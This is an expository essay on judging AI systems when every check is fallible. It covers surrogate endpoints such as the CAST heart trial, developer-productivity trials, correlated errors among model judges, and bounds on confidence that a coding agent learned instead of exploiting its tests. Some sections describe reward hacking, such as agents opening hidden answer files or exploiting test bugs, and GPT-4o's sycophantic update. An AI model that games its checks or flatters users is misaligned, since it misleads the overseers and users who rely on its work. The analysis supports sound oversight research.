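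An alarm can also mean that the expensive check has changed. Li's expensive judge was a commercial model, which its provider could replace without notice. To detect this, Li set aside 200 outputs with fixed human labels and had the current judge rescore one of them after every five new outputs. A change in the product cannot affect those scores, so a shift in them points to the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rescoring detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With rescoring included, monitoring cost about 64% as much as scoring everything with the expensive judge. The invoicing company could use its known-good controls the same way to detect shifts in its engineers' standards, and could replace the controls when its own idea of a good repair changes.

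## Real-world outcomes as the most expensive check

The invoicing company's reviews only show what its engineers would accept. The company could instead release the repairs and see whether customers' accounts come out right. Field results can reveal consequences that no panel foresees, such as a correct repair that slows the program so much that a customer starts sending invoices late. These results may seem to be the final check, because they show what happens to customers rather than what someone predicts will happen. Doctors have had to consider for decades whether real-world outcomes can serve as a final check.

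### Heart drugs that improved the proxy

Some people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors in the 1980s knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat can also set off a fatal heart rhythm, so suppressing the beats with drugs seemed likely to save lives, but *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew whether it did.

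The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with a placebo. From June 1987, doctors at 27 centres enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to the registry record that Veeva reproduces, patients first tried the treatment openly, and only those who responded entered the randomised comparison. The proxy had therefore already improved in these patients. During the comparison, neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug or a placebo.

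The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many of the treated patients were dying. In the final count reported by Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.7.

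The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the investigators changed the protocol to enrol patients at greater risk of serious rhythm disturbances, who presumably had more to gain. They stopped this trial early too, because more patients died on moricizine than on placebo. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, so a panel of cardiologists reading the heart traces would have seen an improvement.

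Philosophers usually take this case to show that clinical statistics are a better guide than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests heavily biased the evidence. He concludes that the case can't settle which kind of evidence is better in general, but his objection does not affect the count of deaths.

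### Why a high correlation is not enough

Medical researchers call a proxy for a patient's eventual outcome a surrogate. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values better. Let ACE(A → B) be the average causal effect of A on B, meaning how much B changes on average when somebody changes A. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the *surrogate paradox* as the case where

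ACE(T → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(T → Y) < 0.

Under the stricter definition, the treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps patients, yet the treatment harms them. CAST does not quite fit because nobody had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats prolongs life. It does fit the looser definition in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), which requires only that the surrogate and the outcome be associated.

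Even when a surrogate correlates strongly with an outcome, a treatment that improves the surrogate can make the outcome worse. The two may share a cause. If a damaged heart produces both extra beats and sudden deaths, suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. That would explain why a drug fails to help, but a drug that kills people must also affect survival by another route. In CAST, 35 of every 1,000 patients died on placebo and 83 on the drugs. If suppressing the beats saved nobody, the drugs killed 48 per 1,000 by another route, and if it saved all 35, they killed 83. This effect can't be estimated from the correlation between extra beats and death in untreated patients, because those patients never took the drugs.

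Even a surrogate that affects the outcome can mislead, since averages may hide differences between patients. Suppose a drug improves the surrogate by one point in 90 patients and worsens it by five points in ten others. Each point gained or lost changes survival by one day for the 90 and by ten days for the other ten. On average, the drug improves the surrogate by 0.4 points, and a point of improvement adds 1.9 days of life. But the drug shortens life by 4.1 days on average, because it worsens the surrogate in the patients whose survival depends on it most.

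*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* lists three conditions that together rule out the looser version. If the company uses its hidden tests to compare a new agent with the old one, they are:

1. For each agent, patches that pass are at least as likely to help the customer as patches that fail.
2. The new agent's patches pass at least as often as the old agent's.
3. Among patches with the same test result, the new agent's help at least as often as the old agent's.

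Suppose 50 of the old agent's 100 patches pass. Of these, 45 help the customer, as do 5 of the 50 that fail, so passing and helping have a correlation of 0.80. The new agent has 70 of its 100 patches pass, but some of those 70 corrupt tax reports. Only 42 of them help, along with 3 of the 30 that fail. The pass rate has risen from 50% to 70% while the share of patches that help has fallen from 50% to 45%, so the first two conditions hold and the third fails.

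The company can check the second condition with the tests alone. But it can't check the third without knowing how often the new agent's patches help, which it hoped to infer from the tests. Figures from earlier versions of the agent may not hold after further training.

A good average outcome can also hide harm to a minority. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people even if it doesn't worsen the surrogate for anyone and improving the surrogate doesn't harm anyone. The company's number of satisfied customers could rise while a few customers get wrong tax bills.

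### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Researchers can also test AI tools with a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR paid them $150 an hour. Most of the finished work went through the projects' ordinary review, the kind of check that METR later used for agents' patches.

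| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. This excludes the speedup that the developers still believed they had after the study.

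The developers were reasonably good at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they could not. But they were wrong about which condition would be faster, so their judgment was not a reliable measure of AI's effect on their speed, even though they could tell long tasks from short ones.

The result also depended on what METR chose to measure. When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, so a study that counted lines might well have reported a gain. The time measurements are imperfect because the developers reported their own hours, although other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. They also don't capture effort, and some developers said AI made the work less tiring.

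Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to programmers who are new to a project, to small projects or to better tools. The result is strong evidence that these developers misjudged the effect of AI, but weak evidence about its effect on anyone using 2026 tools.

### Self-selection in the follow-up

METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

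Randomising the tasks could not prevent selection bias in which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If the developer submits only the first 60, even a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of 5%.

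Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

METR believes the tools had probably started saving time, and its figures probably understate how much. But it calls its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the tools' real effect on these developers. The difference from the 2025 result is therefore poor evidence of how much the tools improved. Paying more might bring back some of the missing developers.

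### An outcome too rare to settle the question

The outcome can be so rare that even a large study provides little evidence about it. Language models do better than experts on some biology benchmarks, raising concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

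The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

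Hong and colleagues designed their study assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the low rate they observed, they calculate that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this study had. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

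The intermediate results look more favourable to AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group. Using a model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but they devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

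People complete intermediate steps more often than they finish the whole task, so measuring those steps allows more precise estimates, but the steps are only surrogates for finishing. If AI helps people start quickly but not recover from a late mistake, it could improve every early step without increasing the number of finished viruses. On the other hand, people who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had twelve.

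The trial also omitted parts of the real danger, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process. After the study, but before learning who had used AI, the team lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original. The models date from mid-2025, and both models and users have probably improved since.

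The invoicing company would face the same difficulty if serious accounting errors were rare. It would have to follow about 5,300 repairs by each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in such errors from 4% to 3% of repairs. Its engineers might find the difference sooner by examining likely causes of error, but they would again be relying on their own judgment.

### From commits to downloads

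"The real-world outcome" may also refer to several different measurements. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimated how output changed after developers adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

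| Measure | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Someone who stopped at commits would report a 180% increase, and someone who looked at releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work between the stages, such as review, which AI did not speed up as much. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the first input grows without limit and human effort stays fixed, the output of the next stage grows at most by a factor of

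(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. With their estimates of θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the limit is about 1.6, so even an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 60%. They describe the model as highly stylised, and it is better for explaining the pattern than for forecasting.

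The comparisons were not randomised, so confounding is a concern. A developer may adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period and would have written more code anyway. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They also applied the method to two products without AI. One showed no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23%, far below the 109% for agents working alongside programmers.

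The figure for releases is less reliable than the one for commits. It covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. It also combines results from different groups, adding a 10-point gain among developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to a 20-point gain among those who adopted agents in 2025. Still, the gains were smaller at later stages for both kinds of tool and for developers with different levels of earlier activity, so the difference between 180% for commits and 30% for releases is unlikely to be due to the sample alone.

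Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer than three months to find them. Apple's figures count ratings instead of downloads, and none of the stores covers software that companies write for their own use. The store data also cover different products from the GitHub estimates and lack a comparison group, so the two do not form the continuous chain that Reynolds requires.

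A different study design can produce a very different estimate, even for code. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program to identify AI-written functions among 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The two studies differ in period, method and the people they describe, so their estimates do not contradict each other. But quoting either as "the effect of AI on programming" would omit these details, which readers need to interpret the number.

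### Users who liked a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Part of the new training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Before release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight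 to the users' reactions and launched the update.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The live comparison was more realistic than the testers' impressions, because it involved real users with real questions. But it mainly recorded whether those users approved of the answers and kept using the product. Because the new reward had trained the model to win approval, the comparison was a poor independent check on that reward. A larger comparison would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good for people. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had focused too much on short-term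 feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The episode shows that a clear doubt from a smaller check, such as expert testing, can justify delaying a release, especially when the favourable field result measures nearly the same thing as the reward. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches on such grounds even when live comparisons look good. The episode does not show that expert testers are generally more reliable than users. Some testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and nobody can estimate their false rejection rate because OpenAI does not say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

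### Matching a field result to a claim

A field result can come very close to the target if the claim is narrow enough. CAST randomised patients and counted deaths, so little besides chance could make it wrong about whether encainide and flecainide raised mortality over ten months in the kind of patient it enrolled. The result is weaker evidence for broader claims. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST to many other heart conditions, although the trial enrolled only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. A doctor may still have good reason to avoid flecainide in other patients until it is tested in them, but CAST doesn't prove that it harms them.

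When developers report real-world results, they should state the period covered and what they did not check. Suppose an invoicing company follows 400 software patches from April to June and receives complaints about 12 of them. It can report a complaint rate of 3% for that period, but it should add that it did not examine tax returns, that customers who left may not have complained, and that engineers had screened the patches first. The complaint rate is only weak evidence that nothing else customers rely on has changed.

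To make that second claim, the company has to look for the harm and wait long enough for it to appear. It could pay an accountant to examine a random sample of customers' books, including those of customers who never complained, and repeat the examination after the next tax return. By then the company will probably have trained another version of the agent, and the findings will apply to the old one.

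## Combining imperfect checks and deciding how many are enough

Until field results arrive, the company has to judge each new version of the agent by hidden tests, a model judge and a panel of engineers, with no answer key to check any of them against. Medical researchers are often in a similar position, with several fallible tests for a disease and no certain one. Statisticians have worked out when researchers can determine from the results how often each test is wrong.

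### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, described a way to estimate how often people make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true facts. The company could apply it to its patches like this:

1. Guess how likely each patch is to be good, for instance from the share of checks that pass it.
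2. Calculate each check's error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each patch is to be good, giving more weight to the checks that err less.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

This works with three checks because they supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three pass-or-fail verdicts can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of the patterns add up to 100%, so seven of the frequencies are free to vary. The seven unknowns are the false acceptance rate and false rejection rate of each check, and the share of patches that are good.

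The method also assumes *conditional independence*. Among good patches, a mistake by one check must not make a mistake by another more or less likely, and the same must hold among bad patches. Two checks then agree more often than chance only because both respond to the quality of the patch. Let s be the share of good patches, and let dᵢ be the rate at which check i passes good patches minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. The covariance between the verdicts of checks i and j is Cᵢⱼ = s(1 − s)dᵢdⱼ, so

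C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃ = s(1 − s)d₁².

The company can calculate the left side from the verdicts alone. A similar formula for all three checks together gives s, and each check's overall pass rate then determines its two error rates. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout would fit the verdicts equally well, so the company also has to assume that its checks pass good patches more often than bad ones.

Two checks on one population give only three free frequencies for five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying two tests to two populations. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six free frequencies and six unknowns: four error rates and the share of people with the disease in each population. The two shares have to differ, because otherwise both populations would have the same expected frequencies.

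Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results for 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

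The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only missed cases, and the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests are much more alike, since a patient whose skin does not react may well test negative on both.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

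Suppose 600 of the company's 1,000 patches are good. Two model judges and the hidden tests each pass 90% of the good patches and 20% of the bad ones, so each judge passes 80 of the 400 bad patches. If the judges erred independently, about 16 bad patches would pass both judges, and the three-check calculation would return the true values. Suppose instead that 48 bad patches pass both.

| | True value | Estimate |
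|---|---|---|
| Share of good patches | 60% | 66% |
| Judges' false acceptance | 20% | 9% |
| Judges' false rejection | 10% | 10% |
| Hidden tests' false acceptance | 20% | 20% |
| Hidden tests' false rejection | 10% | 16% |

When both judges wrongly pass a patch, the calculation often counts the patch as good and the hidden tests' failing it as an error. The estimates reproduce all eight observed frequencies exactly, but only seven of those frequencies are free to vary, and seven unknowns can fit them whether or not the checks are independent. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) found the same pattern in medical testing, where the estimated error rates come out too low for dependent observers and too high for independent ones.

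How much bias comes from ignoring dependence between checks varies with its source. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) finds that when tests share an influence, such as disease severity, ignoring it generally causes little bias if the influence is moderate. But it notes that the dependence is greatest when the influence is either present or absent, with no degrees between, and affects both tests very strongly. An exploit that fools both judges whenever it occurs is such an influence.

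A fourth check would help the company model the dependence. Four checks give 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six to spare. But four checks also form six pairs, and each pair could need one dependence term for good patches and another for bad ones, which makes 12 possible terms. The company has to decide which to include, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding beforehand, from knowledge of how the tests work. Two judges that read a patch without running it are an obvious pair to treat as dependent.

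### Patches from before and after the penalty

The company might treat patches from before and after the penalty as Hui and Walter's two populations. This fails if training has changed which mistakes the agent makes and, as a result, the checks' error rates.

Suppose half the patches are good both before and after the penalty, so the agent has not improved. The hidden tests and the model judge each pass 90% of good patches in both periods. Each also passes 50% of bad patches before the penalty and 70% after it, because the new exploits are harder to spot. The two checks err independently in both periods. The calculation would put the share of good patches at 72% before the penalty and 95% after it, and it would again fit the data perfectly.

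Two groups of bug reports that the same agent handled, such as those about discounts and those about currency conversion, would be safer populations. The company would still have to ask whether its checks are equally reliable on both.

Ranking two agents takes less information than measuring error rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, proved that a single pass-or-fail judge is enough if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model it judges, because its pass rate then rises whenever the share of good answers rises. With three or more grades, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine the right order. On real benchmarks, they found that some rankings held up when they allowed for uncertainty about the judges' accuracy and others did not. The example above violates their condition too, since both checks' pass rates rise from 70%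 to 80% without any improvement.

### How often model judges err together

Researchers can measure shared mistakes directly using questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Some of the excess may be because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

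Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever it matched a mistake in the key. It underrated stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement that two models would reach by chance given their accuracy:

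(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Among 130 models, this measure was higher for more capable ones. Judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. If the invoicing company's judge and agent share a base model, the company should expect the judge to be lenient.

For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, statisticians summarise the loss of information as an effective number of judges:

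n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This number stays below 1/ρ however large the panel is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people per question. The average correlation (ρ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Dawid and Skene's method and other weighted votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

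Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten small open-weight judges (five models, each with two prompts) were equivalent to 3.5. In some comparisons of two systems, treating each of the ten judges' votes as a separate observation gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair of answers counted once.

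Using judges from several companies does not stop their errors from overlapping. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 among frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors overlapped much less between frontier and small models, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number, which measures how little the judges duplicate one another, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just the three frontier judges from different companies. A panel of poor judges can still have a high effective number.

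Part of the 0.56 may come from errors in the answer key. When a reference label is wrong, accurate judges all disagree with it, which is scored as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the ten small judges' correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges erred on 37% of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. The frontier judges erred on only 8%. If 3% of the labels were wrong and those judges' real mistakes were independent, their measured correlation would still be about 0.32. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the same three judges disagreed with 29% of the labels, with a correlation of 0.60. They may be making the same mistakes, or they may share a defensible view of safety that the labellers did not hold.

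### Patches with no single right verdict

All these methods assume that each output is either good or bad and that only the checks are uncertain. But some outputs have no single right rating. An engineer might think it reasonable either to accept a clumsy repair or to send it back.

Suppose ten engineers review such a repair. Four think only "accept" is reasonable, and six think either verdict is. If the form allows only one answer and the six reject the repair out of caution, the majority label is "reject", by six to four. If the six are in a hurry to release it, all ten accept. The engineers hold the same opinions in both cases, but a model judge that accepts the repair is marked wrong in the first and right in the second.

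Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this can lead to the wrong choice of judge. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that looked best by the usual method, agreement with a single label per comment, performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for comments with several reasonable ratings. The two methods can disagree because people and models choose differently among reasonable ratings when they can give only one.

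The company can let its engineers mark both verdicts as reasonable, and decide separately how to treat such patches. It can also ask narrower questions, since "does this repair change the tax report?" has fewer defensible answers than "would you accept this?" A majority vote does not remove the ambiguity. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, refer deep disagreements between experts to a larger group and finally to a vote. The resulting label can be used to train a judge, but it no longer shows that reasonable experts disagreed. If the company applied Dawid and Skene's method to these ambiguous patches, it would still get error rates, but "good" would mean little more than whatever the checks tend to agree on.

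### A ceiling on confidence

Suppose the company is deciding about a whole version of the agent and sets a pass mark for each check in advance. Before seeing the results, it thinks learning and exploit migration are equally likely. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Check | Passes if the agent learned | Passes if it migrated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Model judge | 0.90 | 0.30 |
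| Engineers | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If the checks err independently, an agent that learned passes all three with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.727, and one that migrated passes with probability 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.018. The first probability is about 40 times the second, so if the two outcomes were equally likely before the checks, the probability that an agent passing all three has learned is about 40/41, or 97.6%.

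Now suppose 5% of exploits lie in a *shared blind spot*, where every check passes them as often as it passes good work. The other 95% pass at the rates in the table. A migrated agent then passes all three checks with probability 0.05 × 0.727 + 0.95 × 0.018 = 0.053, about three times the earlier probability. Confidence falls to 93%. The next table shows what happens as the company adds more panels of engineers, each as good as the first.

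| Checks passed | Confidence with no blind spot | Confidence with a 5% blind spot | Chance that an agent that learned fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | 60.6% | 5% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 15% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 93.2% | 27% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 95.2% | 47% |

With the blind spot, no number of such checks takes confidence above 95.2%. To see why, let u be the share of exploits in the blind spot, G the chance that an agent that learned passes every check, and B the chance that an exploit outside the blind spot does. The likelihood ratio, which multiplies the company's prior odds of learning, is

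G / (uG + (1 − u)B) ≤ G / (uG) = 1/u.

More checks can push B towards zero, but uG shrinks only as fast as G. With u = 0.05, the ratio cannot exceed 20, so even odds can rise to at most 20 to 1, or 95.2%. A company that started out thinking migration four times as likely as learning could not get past 83.3% for learning. To reach 99% from even odds, it would need a blind spot of about 1% or less. Having the engineers review more patches does not raise these limits.

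### When another check costs more than it saves

The last column of the table shows the price of demanding more passes. Suppose the company loses $1 million if it accepts an agent that migrated, and $200,000 if it rejects one that learned. Let q be the prior chance of learning, and let Gₖ and Aₖ be the chances that an agent that learned and one that migrated pass the first k checks. Requiring one more pass is worthwhile only if

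(1 − q) × $1,000,000 × (Aₖ − Aₖ₊₁) > q × $200,000 × (Gₖ − Gₖ₊₁) + the average cost of running the check.

Adding a second panel of engineers as the fourth check lowers A from 0.0534 to 0.0326, which saves about $10,400 per version on average. It also lowers G from 0.727 to 0.618, which costs about $10,900 in wrong rejections, so the fourth check is not worth having even if it is free.

The same conclusion follows from considering what the company would do if an agent failed the fourth check. With these losses, it should accept any agent that is more than five-sixths (83.3%) likely to have learned. An agent that passes three checks and fails the fourth is still 84.0% likely to have learned, so the company should accept it anyway, and the fourth check can't change the decision.

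After two passes, confidence is 80.0%, which is too low to accept a version. Without the third check, by the engineers, the company would do best to reject every version, at an average loss of $100,000. Their check lowers the average loss to about $54,000, so their verdict is worth up to $86,000 each time the company asks for it.

The fourth check would be a bad buy even without the blind spot, because so few exploits get past the first three that it would save only about $8,100. But the blind spot does affect which check the company should buy instead. Suppose an accountant examines test customers' books and passes 85% of agents that learned, as the engineers do, but only 10% of agents with any exploit, including those in the blind spot. This check saves about $24,000 per version for the same $10,900 in wrong rejections, and raises confidence to 99.1%. The company should pay up to about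 $33,700 each time it uses the accountant.

A less thorough accountant could still be worth hiring. At $10,000 each, examinations pay for themselves if they fail at least 39% of the exploits that all the other checks miss. If they were free, they would have to fail about 18%, only slightly more than the 15% of good agents they fail by mistake. The company should therefore judge a candidate check mainly by how many of the exploits missed by existing checks it catches, and much less by its overall accuracy.

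### Planting known exploits

The company can't measure the blind spot from its checks' results on ordinary agents, since the checks pass blind-spot exploits as readily as good work. But it can instruct copies of the agent to use known exploits and count how many copies pass every check. It can run the least expensive checks first and send only the agents that pass to the engineers, who should not know which agents were instructed to use exploits.

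Suppose 4 of 200 planted copies pass all three checks, a pass rate of 2% with a 95% upper bound of about 4.5%. Since the pass rate is at least uG, the blind spot covers at most 0.045/0.727, or 6.2%, of exploits like these. Confidence in an agent that passes is then at least 94%. This bound doesn't require the checks to be independent, because the company measures how often an exploit passes all of them.

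How often models use a planted exploit depends on which exploits the company plants. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games so that a program could detect whenever a model used one. In some games the model could open a hidden file with the answer or take advantage of a bug in the game's code. In others it could read its opponent's instructions or tamper with what the opponent saw. Averaged over 12 models, the share of attempts that used an exploit ranged from 3.8% for tampering to 34.8% for bugs.

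A model's use of one exploit did not reliably predict its use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answers but exploited bugs in 28% of attempts. GLM-5.1 opened the answers in 10% of attempts and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. If all four of the invoicing company's survivors came from 50 copies that had changed the test program's settings, the pass rate for that exploit would be 8%. The 2% average would then be far too optimistic if training pushed the agent towards that exploit.

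The company can't plant exploits that nobody has thought of, and these are probably harder to catch than the planted ones, because engineers can design checks for exploits they know about. Let k be the share of migrated agents that use an unknown exploit, and assume the worst case, in which every check passes these agents as often as it passes good work. With k = 10%, the bound of 94% drops to about 87%. If k exceeds about 15%, confidence could be below the 83.3% that the company needs to accept the agent, no matter how many known exploits it plants.

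The company could estimate k from its own history by calculating the share of discovered exploits that were of a kind not on its list at the time. If 3 of the last 20 were not of a listed kind, the estimate is 15%. But the history includes only exploits that some check eventually caught, so the true share may be higher.

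## Whether confidence is justified when no check is final

According to the verifier regress, the invoicing company can validate each fallible check only with another fallible check. This implies that the company can never be certain its agent learned to fix bugs. To show that the company should have no confidence at all, a critic must also assume that a check provides no evidence until somebody has established that the check is reliable.

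A calculation counts against that assumption. Suppose reliable engineers pass 85% of agents that learned and 10% of agents that migrated to another exploit, while unreliable engineers pass half of each group. The company thinks its engineers are 70% likely to be reliable. An agent that learned then passes with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.745, and one that migrated passes with probability 0.22. If the two kinds of agent were equally likely before the check, a pass raises the probability that the agent learned to 77%, compared with 89% if the company knew its engineers were reliable. Doubt about the engineers weakens the evidence from a pass but doesn't remove it. The critic will now ask how the company arrived at 70%.

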